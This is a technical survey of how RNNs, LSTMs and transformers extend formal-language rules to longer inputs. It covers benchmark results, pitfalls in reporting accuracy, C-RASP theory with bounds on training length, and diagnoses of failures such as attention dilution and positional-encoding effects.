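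The same thing happened on Unmarked Reversal, which has no # between the two halves. A network that checked only for even length would score about 77%, and many RNN and LSTM runs scored exactly 76.3%.

When Butoi and colleagues examined some of the errors, they found that the hardest strings on Cycle Navigation, where all three architectures reached only 93%, had the right format but the wrong final position. For transformers on the bracket language and on (01)\*, the hardest negatives were generally one or two edits away from a correct string, even though such negatives were common in the training set.

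The choice of negatives can change a rule's sensitivity. Almost no random string belongs to (01)\*, so changing one symbol of a random string almost never changes the answer. In the FLaRe data, half the strings belong, and changing any symbol in one of them makes it no longer belong. Butoi and colleagues therefore describe the language as low-sensitivity under uniform sampling but high-sensitivity under their own sampling. A prediction based on average sensitivity over all strings may not apply to a test with a different mix of strings.

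### Where the studies agree and differ

| | Delétang and colleagues | Butoi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | write an output string | accept or reject |
| Training data | 128 million new strings | 10,000 fixed strings |
| Training lengths | 1 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
| Test lengths | 41 to 500 | 0 to 500 |
| Score | share of output symbols correct | share of strings classified correctly |
| Main result | best run | mean run and best run |
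| RNN and LSTM | one layer | five layers |

In both studies, transformers failed on parity, while at least some RNNs and LSTMs solved it perfectly. None of the three standard architectures could reliably reverse or copy long strings in either study, at least when the network had to answer without first writing out intermediate steps.

The two studies got opposite results on Even Pairs. In the earlier study, by Delétang and colleagues, the average transformer scored 67.7% and the average RNN 100%. In the later one, the average transformer scored 99% and the average RNN 60%. The task format cannot explain this, because in both versions the network reads a binary string and gives one yes-or-no answer. About half of the tasks in the earlier study were classification tasks of this kind. The amount of training data is a more likely cause, since the earlier networks were trained on 12,800 times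 as many strings. Network depth may matter too, but the studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause.

The two studies' best runs on Even Pairs are much closer, with every architecture scoring at least 96% in both. All three architectures can learn the rule, but how often they do so differs between the studies.

The task format does seem to matter for Cycle Navigation. RNNs and LSTMs reached 100% when they only had to name the final position, but only 93% when they had to judge a whole string that included a proposed answer. Butoi and colleagues suggest that having to check the string's format as well may have made the task harder.

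They also found that performance usually stayed stable as strings got longer, whereas in the earlier study it often fell sharply. This stability doesn't show that the networks learned the full rule, because a network that checks only for one # would score about the same at any length.

### What a percentage can hide

Per-symbol accuracy can be much higher than the share of strings that are entirely correct. If a network must produce 500 symbols and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole string right with probability p⁵⁰⁰.

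| Accuracy per symbol | 500-symbol strings with no error |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 10²³ |
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 95% |

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If they all fall in the same few strings, many more strings will be entirely correct than independence would predict. The simplest solution is to report the share of fully correct strings. The problem does not arise for tasks such as parity, where the output is a single symbol.

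Correct guesses also inflate the score. In Reverse String, a network that got 40 symbols of every output right and guessed the rest would average 60.9% over lengths 41 to 500. The best LSTM in Delétang and colleagues' study had the same score. The match may be a coincidence, but a network can score 61% with very little ability to reverse longer strings.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) measured how much a small tolerance for errors can matter in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, a study of how well networks work out a language's rule from examples. In aⁿbⁿ, every symbol after the first b is predictable, including the end of the string. A network that always predicts another b gets only the end wrong, so when n is 1,000 it makes one mistake in 1,000 predictions. Yet it hasn't learned the rule, which requires the b's to stop when there are as many b's as a's.

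Their benchmark, BLISS, gives higher scores to networks that generalize further from less data. A network has an index of b if it trains on 1,000/b strings and then handles the next 1,000 × b strings in order of length. For example, a network with an index of 10 on aⁿbⁿ trained on 100 strings, the longest with n = 20, and handled every n up to 10,020. They calculated the index twice, first allowing errors on 0.5% of the predictions and then allowing none.

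On aⁿbⁿ, an LSTM scored 10 with the tolerance and below 1 without it. Of the 24 combinations of six languages and four kinds of network, 12 reached an index of at least 1 with the tolerance and 4 without it. Three of those four used networks that Lan and colleagues had trained to minimize description length. This objective adds the network's size in bits to the usual prediction loss, so it favours small networks that still predict well. Gradient descent cannot minimize this objective, so they used an evolutionary search, which failed to find a good network for the other three languages.

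### Best runs and typical runs

Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the right algorithm at all. They describe it as the best of 10 random seeds, but they also took the best over other settings, so each task's score is the best of 30 runs for the RNN and LSTM, 150 for the transformer and 180 for the Tape-RNN. If 1% of runs succeed, the chance of seeing at least one success rises from 26% with 30 runs to 84% with 180.

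The means in their appendix give a different picture. The table counts how many of the 15 tasks reach 90%.

| Architecture | Best run | Mean over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4 | 4 |
| LSTM | 5 | 4 |
| Transformer | 2 | 0 |
| Stack-RNN | 7 | 6 |
| Tape-RNN | 11 | 6 |

The transformer's best score on Bucket Sort was 91.9%, but its mean was 35.7%. The Tape-RNN's best score on Missing Duplicate was 100%, and its mean was 66.1%.

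A mean can also be misleading, because a network often either learns the rule or fails completely. For the simple RNN on parity, Delétang and colleagues report a mean of 95.5% and a standard deviation of 14.2 points. Nine perfect runs and one at 55% would give exactly those figures. Butoi and colleagues report a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 24 points for the RNN on the same task, about what four perfect runs and six close to chance would give. Probably no run scored near 71%. A list of individual scores, or the share of runs that succeed, would be more informative than either statistic.

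Validation on short strings does not reliably identify the runs that do well on long strings. In one set of LSTMs that Butoi and colleagues trained on Marked Reversal, the run with the lowest validation loss classified every short validation string correctly but scored 58% on the long test. In a set trained with a different objective, the selected LSTM scored 97% on the validation strings and 95% on the long test, although the crude format check would also score about 95% on that test. Anyone relying on a particular network should therefore test that network on long strings, because the best and average results for its architecture don't show how well it will do.

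### Where the test stops

An average over test lengths can hide a failure near the end of the range. On a task with two possible answers, a network could be perfect up to length 408, guess on longer strings up to length 500, and still reach Delétang and colleagues' 90% threshold. They plot accuracy against length for this reason, and some of the networks they count as successful get slightly worse on longer strings. They attribute the decline to small numerical errors that build up with each step.

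A network may also start to fail just beyond the longest test string. Lan and colleagues collected earlier results on LSTMs that show this. In 2019 Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of balanced brackets of one type, up to 50 symbols long. The networks performed well up to length 100, the longest tested, and the researchers concluded that LSTMs could learn the language. El-Naggar and colleagues tested longer strings in 2022 and found wrong predictions before length 1,000.

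Results on aⁿbⁿ depend on the experiment as well as the architecture. Gers and Schmidhuber reported in 2001 that an LSTM trained up to n = 30 worked up to n = 1,000. Weiss and colleagues reported in 2018 that an LSTM trained up to n = 100 was accepting incorrect strings by n = 256. The two teams used different training data and different definitions of success, so the numbers are hard to compare.

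No finite test can prove that a network is correct at every length. One of Lan and colleagues' networks for aⁿbⁿ made no errors up to n = 35,000, and they stopped there only because longer strings took too long to process. The network has a single hidden unit, which counts the a's and b's. With a network that small, a researcher can try to prove from the weights that it is correct for every n, as Lan and others did for similar networks in 2022.

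## Predicting which rules transformers extend to longer inputs

A transformer is likely to extend a rule to longer strings if a program can check the rule by counting symbols and comparing the counts. Theorists have formalized this idea with a small programming language called C-RASP. In experiments, whether a rule can be written in C-RASP predicts length generalization better than the rule's place in the Chomsky hierarchy or in the standard classes of regular languages.

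### Why expressibility and sensitivity were not enough

The first theoretical results concerned what transformers can express. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) studied transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the best-matching position instead of averaging over many. Hahn proved that these transformers cannot recognize parity. Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that they recognize only languages in AC⁰.

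Ordinary transformers average over the symbols they attend to, so if a network spreads its attention over n symbols, changing one of them moves the average by about 1/n. Hahn showed that the effect on the output shrinks at the same rate if the weights are bounded. Since changing any one symbol flips the answer to parity, the network's confidence must fall towards chance as strings get longer.

Chiang and Cholak later found a way around this limit, showing that some weights do compute parity. Hahn and Rofin explain why training rarely finds them. To turn a difference of 1/n into opposite answers, the network must amplify it about n-fold, using either large weights or layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. This also magnifies any small error in the weights, so the weights that compute parity are isolated points, and the margin for error around them shrinks as strings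 get longer. Gradient descent tends to end up in broader regions, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and the rules found there have low sensitivity.

This explains parity but not the flip-flop. Transformers make errors on the flip-flop outside the training distribution even though its average sensitivity does not grow with length.

*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou et al., 2023) starts from programs instead. In RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021, each instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Zhou and colleagues restricted it to RASP-L, which limits how a program can use positions, and conjectured that transformers length-generalize on the tasks that simple RASP-L programs solve. Their experiments supported the conjecture, but *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*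 (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) points out two gaps. Nobody had proved a connection between the programs and length generalization, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacked a program. The paper addresses both gaps with C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang had introduced earlier that year.

### Rules as counts and comparisons

A C-RASP program is a list of lines, and each line has a value at every position in the string. A line can test which symbol is at the current position. It can count the positions so far where an earlier line was true (written #[…]). It can also add, subtract and compare counts, or combine earlier lines with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

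Majority, here meaning at least as many a's as b's, takes one line:

```
accept:  #[a] ≥ #[b]
```

The language (ab)\* takes two. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for brackets nested up to any fixed depth, and a depth limit of 1 turns it into this:

```
bad:     #[a] − #[b] < 0  or  #[a] − #[b] > 1
accept:  #[bad] = 0  and  #[a] = #[b]
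```

On abba, the difference between the counts runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The counts are equal at the end, but the third position is bad, so the program rejects the string.

For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the first line checks the order of the symbols and the second compares their totals:

```
bad:     (symbol is a and #[b] + #[c] > 0)  or  (symbol is b and #[c] > 0)
accept:  #[bad] = 0  and  #[a] = #[b]  and  #[b] = #[c]
```

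A transformer can carry out such a program line by line, using evenly spread attention to compare counts as proportions. This comparison is difficult because two counts that differ by one at position i give proportions that differ by only about 1/i. Huang and colleagues allow the network an exact step function for the comparison, which real networks can only approximate.

They also define a larger version of C-RASP for transformers with positional encodings. Its programs can use periodic information, such as whether the current position is even, and local information, such as which symbol came just before. The language (aa)\* has a program only in this larger version. The program checks that every symbol is an a and that the last position is even.

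### Why parity and the flip-flop have no program

Parity is easy to check up to a limit because the program can list the cases #[a] = 0, or #[a] = 2, or #[a] = 4, and so on, but without a limit the list never ends.

A short argument shows that programs that count only the symbols themselves cannot compute parity. Among strings of a's and b's with the same length and last symbol, each comparison changes its result at most twice as the number of a's rises one at a time. A program with a fixed number of comparisons can therefore change its answer only a fixed number of times, but parity changes at every step. Programs that count the results of earlier counts need a harder proof, which Huang and colleagues base on previous work on logics that can express "most positions".

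Their version of the flip-flop has three symbols, a and b, which each write a value, and e, which leaves the value unchanged. The language contains the strings whose last symbol other than e is b. Any number of e's may follow the last write, so the program can't rely on the current symbol and has to work out from counts which write came last.

The counts eventually stop being informative. If a string repeats the pattern of one a followed by a long run of b's many times, the counts are, roughly speaking, so large or so far apart that one more a does not change the result of any comparison. But it does change the value of the flip-flop. Yang, Veseli and colleagues turn this into a general test for any two effects x and y. The test applies x followed by enough repetitions of y, repeats that block enough times, and then applies x once more. If a regular language has a C-RASP program without positional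 information, the last x must make no difference. The flip-flop fails the test when x is "write a" and y is "write b". Passing the test does not guarantee that a program exists.

### An idealized learner

To connect programs with learning, Huang and colleagues replace gradient descent with an idealized procedure. For each n, the procedure considers all transformers that have room for n symbols and give the right output on every string of up to n/2 symbols. It then selects one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest among them. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, several measures of weight size, and a penalty for attention that depends only on the positions of two symbols. The penalty discourages accidental links between distant positions that never occur together in training. The score does not include the network's width.

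The theorem involves a limit transformer, a mathematical object that resembles a transformer but has no maximum input length. Its use of position must be periodic or local, as in the larger version of C-RASP. Huang and colleagues prove that two conditions are equivalent:

- A single limit transformer computes the rule at every length.
- The scores of the selected transformers stay below some bound as n grows, and beyond some length N₀, every selected transformer is correct on all strings up to its full length n.

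Limit transformers can run every C-RASP program, so any rule with such a program satisfies both conditions. It is still unknown whether every rule that a limit transformer computes has a C-RASP program.

The proof works by elimination. There are infinitely many transformers, but a bound on the score limits the selected ones to finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by each of them, only correct algorithms remain.

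The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The learner sees every string up to length n/2, fits them all perfectly and finds a nearly optimal network, none of which happens in ordinary training. The transformers sharpen their attention by a factor of the logarithm of the input length, and their positional encodings must affect the computation in the same way wherever a string starts. Standard training does not use the score either, although Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random initialization tends to keep the penalty on positional attention small. The theorem also gives no value for N₀.

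The guarantee is weaker for rules that no limit transformer computes. Huang and colleagues prove only that the learner keeps failing on such a rule for some choice of training lengths. Those lengths may be much shorter than half the test length, so the learner might still generalize the rule from length n/2 to length n.

They also give a way to prove that no limit transformer exists for a given rule. When a string of 2N symbols is split in half, a limit transformer needs only about log N bits of information about the first half to process the second, because its attention sorts the earlier positions into a fixed number of groups and uses only the size and total of each group. Checking whether the second half copies the first takes about N bits, since any symbol could differ. So no limit transformer can copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers, since adding zero to a number amounts to copying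 it.

### The first test of the prediction

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For the regular languages, the transformer had to give the set of legal next symbols at every position, and one mistake made the whole string count as wrong.

Bhattamishra and colleagues had assembled the 17 languages in 2020 and found that LSTMs did well on all of them, while transformers failed on some that looked very simple. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four, which include the flip-flop. Transformers with positional encodings generalized only on the 13 that have programs. When a program needed no positional information, transformers without positional encodings generalized too.

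The results for copying also matched the prediction. Transformers could copy longer strings if no symbol occurred twice, but had difficulty when symbols repeated. If every symbol is unique, the network can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and output the symbol that followed it. This method is ambiguous when symbols repeat, because there can be more than one earlier occurrence.

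This was a limited test of length. Huang and colleagues tried increasingly complex networks until one did well on strings of nearly 100 symbols, so the only strings they didn't use to choose the network were those of 101 to 150 symbols, at most three times the training length.

### Deciding whether a regular language has a program

Huang and colleagues had to find each program or impossibility proof by hand. In 2026, Yang, Veseli and colleagues found a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program without positional information.

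They show that a cascade of bounded counters can track exactly these languages. The cascade works as in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, except that each machine is a counter that moves up and down between fixed limits and records a violation if it leaves them. Every r-trivial rule has such a cascade, as do some aperiodic rules, but no rule that needs a modular counter does. However, transformers tested on StateBench do worse on r-trivial rules than this predicts.

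The procedure builds the cascade one counter at a time, each time looking for a counter that stays within fixed limits and separates states that the earlier counters cannot. If the counters eventually separate all the states, the language has a program. If no useful counters remain before then, it has none. The running time is polynomial in the size of the language's monoid, but the monoid can have as many as kᵏ elements for an automaton with k states.

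The similar languages (ab|bbaa)\* and (ab|aabb)\* illustrate the procedure. In both, the first counter can add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b. For (ab|bbaa)\*, two states then share the value −1. A second counter separates them by adding 1 whenever the first reaches −1 and subtracting 2 whenever it reaches −2.

| Read since the last complete block | First counter | Second counter | Legal next symbol |
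|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | a or b |
| a | 1 | 0 | b |
| b | −1 | 1 | b |
| bb | −2 | −1 | a |
| bba | −1 | 0 | a |

The two counters have a different pair of values in every state. A C-RASP program can compute both and check that the pair is always one of these five.

For (ab|aabb)\*, the first counter again gives two states the same value.

| Read since the last complete block | First counter | Legal next symbol |
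|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | a |
| a | 1 | a or b |
| aa | 2 | b |
| aab | 1 | b |

This time, no second counter can separate them. A second counter would have to return to its starting value after each complete block, or it would grow without limit as the block repeated. The block aabb is ab with an extra ab inserted in the middle, which takes the first counter from 1 to 2 and back to 1. So the extra ab must add nothing to the second counter. It is also the only difference between having read a and having read aab, so the second counter has the same value in both states.

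The language (ab|aabb)\* in effect contains a flip-flop, because from either state "a" or state "aab", reading ba always leads to "a" and reading baab always leads to "aab". As the theory predicts, transformers extended (ab|bbaa)\* to longer strings and failed on (ab|aabb)\*.

### The test on 125 languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues then tested the prediction on 125 regular languages, 100 of which they generated systematically. For each language, they sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, used 80% of them for training, and tested the networks on strings of up to 500 symbols. The networks had to output the automaton's state after each symbol.

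Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond length 50 for languages with a program but fell rapidly for the others, usually soon after length 50. Ten times as much data did not change the pattern on the 100 generated languages. The same pattern held for 50 languages that were more complex, with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

Several choices limit what these results say about transformers in general:

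- **No positional encodings.** The networks could detect order only because each position attends to itself and earlier positions. This matters for (ab|aabb)\*, whose strings consist of runs of one or two a's, each followed by an equally long run of b's. A program that could look back a few positions could check this, so the theory does not predict failure for transformers with suitable positional encodings.
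- **Separator tokens.** Yang, Veseli and colleagues put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state only at the separators. Otherwise, a network could sometimes read the state off the latest symbol without tracking anything.
- **Selected configurations.** Among the network sizes and learning rates that gave perfect accuracy on short strings, they chose the combination that did best on the longest test strings.
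- **Selected runs.** They tried up to 1,000 random initializations for each language, stopped after five had reached perfect accuracy on short strings, and reported the best of the five in their main results.

The choice of configurations and runs favours success, which makes the failures on languages without a program more convincing, since even the best runs did not generalize. For languages with a program, the main results show that training can find a network that generalizes, but not how often it will. The average over the five successful runs followed the same pattern, but it excludes the runs that did not fit the short strings.

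Other experiments are less favourable to the theory. Li and Cotterell reported in 2025 that transformers consistently failed to generalize on languages that are not r-trivial, even though some of these languages have programs. Yang, Veseli and colleagues reply that only three of the languages tested were of this kind, and that the networks had to accept or reject whole strings instead of predicting at every position.

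Butoi and colleagues' best transformer scored only 82% on the bracket language, another difficult case because the language has a program that counts the openings and closings of each type at each depth. Those networks also had to accept or reject strings, so the task format may partly explain the low score. But even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees success only when the training strings are long enough.

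### How long the training strings must be

If two finite-state automata with m and n states agree on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols, they agree on all strings.

This follows from sorting the states of both automata together into two groups, accepting and rejecting, and then splitting groups in rounds. Each round splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same next symbol, until no group splits. After k rounds, two states are in different groups exactly when some string of at most k symbols tells them apart. Each round adds at least one group and there are only m + n states, so there can be at most m + n − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still together at the end, the automata are equivalent.

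Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example with two states. If a learner knows that the rule is a two-state automaton over a and b, the correct answers for the seven strings of length 0, 1 and 2 are enough to identify parity. Transformers fail on parity after training on strings of up to 50 symbols. Those strings contain enough information to identify the rule, but only for a learner that considers nothing except small automata.

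We can also ask how long a string it might take to tell apart two C-RASP programs of a given size. Chen and colleagues found bounds for two restricted cases in 2025. If programs cannot count the results of earlier counts, the required length grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. The other bound is for a restricted kind of program with two levels of counting.

In general, though, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no computable bound exists, even for two levels. Their proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. A C-RASP program can recognize strings that encode solutions of such an equation. For example, this string encodes 2 · 3 = 6:

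```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

There are two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters let the program check, by comparing counts at each y and Y, that every block contains as many z's as there are x's. Similar programs handle addition and constants, and a longer program can combine any number of equations.

If the equations have no solution, the program rejects every string. With a computable bound, an algorithm could decide whether the equations have a solution by running the program on every string up to the bound. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, so no computable bound exists.

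Even when a solution exists, it can be very large. The smallest solution of x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ in positive whole numbers has w = 422,481. A program for this equation would reject every string shorter than that, just like a program that rejects everything, but would accept some longer string.

This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that a sufficient length exists for each rule with a program. No general method can calculate that length from the program's size. This result concerns the worst case, and many rules need only short strings.

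### Bounds for simpler programs

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues do prove a bound on the length of training strings needed for programs that can compare counts with constants but not with each other. This fragment, called C-RASP₊, can check whether a string has at least 100 a's but not whether it has more a's than b's. It is as expressive as transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention. The training strings need to be at most exponentially long in the size of the program, and some programs do need strings that long. For example, the condition #[a] = 1,000,000 takes only a few characters to write, but the shortest string that satisfies it has a million symbols.

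The number of strings up to such a length is doubly exponential, which would make the training set impossibly large. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these strings are unnecessary. If two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then one b". The description's length is polynomial in the size of the programs, so an exponential number of training strings is enough. The same holds for programs with only one level of counting.

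They use this result to explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP prediction. The rule "an even number of a's, and at most 2k of them" has a program for every k, so it should generalize, but in experiments transformers fail on it even at moderate k, such as 50. The program has to list k + 1 separate cases, so the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k. The program for "more than k a's" needs only the number k, and its bound is polynomial in k. Transformers generalize almost perfectly on that rule.

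The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound only gives a number of strings that is enough, and capped parity might need far fewer. Still, the size of the shortest program seems to matter, as well as whether a program exists.

### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the length and number of training strings together. It considers transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings. These transformers can express only r-trivial rules, and when reading a string they behave like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left.

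A random string of 15 letters satisfies the rule "all 15 letters of the alphabet have occurred" about three times in a million, while a random string of 50 letters satisfies it about 60% of the time. A network trained on short strings will therefore almost never see a positive example, however many strings it gets.

Henry and colleagues compare the trained network with one that computes the rule correctly. Running the two side by side gives a single automaton that also moves only forwards, in at most C steps. A training string is sure to be informative about longer strings once it has taken the automaton as far as it can go. If the alphabet has s symbols, each random symbol has a chance of at least 1/s of moving the automaton forwards until it reaches a final state. For N random strings of length K, the error rate on longer strings is then at most proportional to

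1 / (N · P), where P is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s.

With two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives the following figures. The last two columns are relative to the number of strings needed when every string is informative.

| Training length K | P | Strings needed | Total symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
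| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 40 |

Below length 10, the formula gives no guarantee, however many strings are used. Just above length 10, adding a few symbols to each string greatly reduces the number of strings needed. Past about length 25, making the strings longer mostly adds symbols to process, with little further reduction in the number of strings.

They checked this by training ordinary transformers on three families of rules and testing them on strings five times as long as those in training. Harder rules needed longer training strings and more of them. For a given rule, using longer strings could greatly reduce the number required. Network size had relatively little effect. The bounds contain constants too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model, and they don't cover rules that compare one count with another, such as majority.

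## Finding why a transformer breaks a rule on longer inputs

A transformer can fail on longer strings because its attention is spread over too many symbols, because the strings include positions that never occurred in training, or because it learned a method that works only on typical training strings. These faults need different remedies. Researchers can often tell them apart by looking at which strings the network gets wrong, but not from its overall accuracy on long strings.

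### Attention spread over too many symbols

Attention gives every position a score and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Suppose one of n positions holds the symbol that determines the answer. In the best case, it has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. If the difference between the two scores is δ, the weight on the relevant position is

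e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

If δ has an upper limit, so does e^δ, but n − 1 keeps growing, so the weight falls towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/n. This is called attention dilution, or dispersion. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that δ has such a limit in every layer if the network's input vectors come from a finite set.

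They also measured δ in the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The formula gives these weights for the values they found:

| Spread δ in Gemma 2B | Weight at n = 50 | Weight at n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (smallest) | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5.69 (average) | 86% | 5.6% |
| 14.78 (largest) | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The theorem holds for every head, but the length at which it matters depends on the spread. The weight drops to one half at about 300 positions for the average spread and at about 2.6 million for the largest.

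Multiplying the scores by log n solves this problem. The term e^δ becomes n^δ, which outgrows n − 1 whenever δ is above 1, so the weight on the relevant position approaches 100%. For comparison with the table, a head with a spread of 5.69 at n = 50 would have a spread of 12.4 at n = 5,000 if the spread grew in proportion to log n. Its weight would then be 98%, compared with 5.6% without the scaling. Heads that count symbols by attending evenly are unaffected, because equal scores stay equal. Huang and colleagues build this scaling into the transformers in their theory.

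Sharper attention helps only if the right position has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. As they doubled the number of items, the head's attention spread out, and sometimes the wrong item scored highest. They therefore propose adjusting the sharpness of a trained network's attention based on the input, and warn that putting all the weight on the top-scoring item can reduce accuracy.

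Dilution need not cause errors. A head can map irrelevant symbols to vectors that add nothing to the average, and layer normalization can then restore the average's size. In that case, the number of relevant symbols sharing the head's attention matters more than the length of the string.

Diluted attention can also leave the answer correct but less certain. In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the network reads a list of distinct symbols and must give equal probability to every symbol not on the list. They proved that if a one-layer network that attends evenly meets a balance condition, and separates missing from present symbols by a margin of at least C on lists of one and two symbols, then it separates them at every length s, but with a guaranteed margin of only 2C/s. If C is 10, the guaranteed margin at length 2 is 10, which makes a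 missing symbol about 22,000 times as likely as a present one. At length 20 the guaranteed margin is 1, which makes it only about 2.7 times as likely.

Two remedies that leave the architecture unchanged helped on this task. One is more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and may lead it to learn larger differences. The other is averaging the weights over the course of training, which smooths out noisy updates. Averaging also helped networks that predicted legal moves in longer games of Othello.

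### Positions that never occurred in training

A positional encoding can put a long string out of distribution. Absolute encodings add a vector for each position number, and the network has not seen the vectors for positions beyond the training length. Rotary encodings rotate the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their positions, so attention scores depend on the distance between two symbols, but long distances are also new to the network. The relative bias in Google's T5 model avoids this by adding a learned number to each score based on distance, with the same number for all distances beyond a threshold. ALiBi, another relative scheme, subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with distance.

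Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared four positional encodings with no encoding. They trained transformers with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, mostly with inputs of up to length 20, and tested them up to length 40. No encoding ranked best overall, followed by the T5 bias and then ALiBi, while rotary and absolute encodings did poorly.

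A transformer without a positional encoding can recover positions if each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. A head that attends evenly then gives the first symbol a weight of 1/i at position i, and later layers can compute i from that weight. Without that restriction, the network processes its input as an unordered collection of symbols.

This explains an apparent conflict with *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), where networks with no positional encoding did badly. Those networks attended in both directions. The experiments used the 15 tasks from Delétang and colleagues, with the same training and test lengths. The paper's method draws random positions between 1 and 2,048 at each training step, sorts them, and assigns them to the symbols in order. A string of three symbols might get positions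 12, 700 and 1,931. Training therefore includes large position numbers, and the network has to rely on order instead of exact position. The table gives the best run's accuracy on six of the tasks.

| Task | None | Absolute (sine and cosine) | Rotary | Relative | Randomized relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse String | 52.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Missing Duplicate | 52.5 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 100 |
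| Duplicate String | 52.8 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| Bucket Sort | 23.7 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 91.9 | 100 |
| Binary Addition | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Parity | 51.9 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 52.2 |

Randomizing positions is a diagnostic test as well as a remedy. The large gains on Reverse String and Missing Duplicate suggest that unfamiliar positions caused much of the failure on those tasks. Accuracy on Parity stayed between 50.3% and 52.6% under all 11 positional encodings tested, so its failure must have another cause.

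Later work has weakened the case for using no positional encoding. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits. Their best run added 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. It used randomized positions and an encoding called FIRE, which divides the distance between two symbols by the current position on a logarithmic scale, so the result stays in the range seen in training. FIRE did better than no encoding in these experiments.

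The data format mattered just as much. Zhou and colleagues wrote the digits in reverse order and put matching letters beside corresponding digits. Without the letters, no encoding generalized to longer numbers. In a smaller experiment, networks trained on 10 digits often used digits next to the correct ones when adding 11-digit numbers, a typical sign of trouble with positions.

A transformer can attend to the wrong position on longer strings even if every position occurs in training. Liu and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer on the flip-flop task, with a positional encoding proportional to the position number. The score that position i gives to position j then contains a term a · i · j, where a depends on the weights. At the end of a string of n symbols, this term is about a · n² for the latest symbols and a · n for the first. In a long enough string, if a is positive, the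 latest symbols outscore a write at the start, even if they all mean "keep". If a is negative, a write at the start outscores a more recent one near the end. The model can therefore be correct at every length only if a = 0.

Liu and colleagues observed this drift in a network trained on strings of 500 symbols. They gave it a string with two writes near the start, followed by 800 keeps. At first its attention stayed on the latest write, but later in the string it moved to recent keeps, which contain no information about the stored value. Sharpening the attention does not correct this kind of error because the attention is already concentrated in one place.

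### Shortcuts that replace step-by-step updates

A six-layer transformer cannot update a state 100 times in one pass, as a recurrent network would, but it can still give the right states on strings of 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues showed how in their 2022 work on automata. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

One shortcut works for every finite-state automaton. The first layer combines the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, the next combines pairs into groups of four, and so on. This takes about log₂ T layers for a string of T symbols, or seven for 100 symbols.

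Soluble rules have shortcuts whose depth does not grow with input length. Parity needs only one layer. Attention adds up the 1s in parallel, and the feedforward part of the layer converts the total to "odd" or "even". Shortcuts for other soluble rules combine such counters with flip-flops, as in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits, Liu and colleagues prove that no fixed depth is enough for non-soluble rules on strings of every length.

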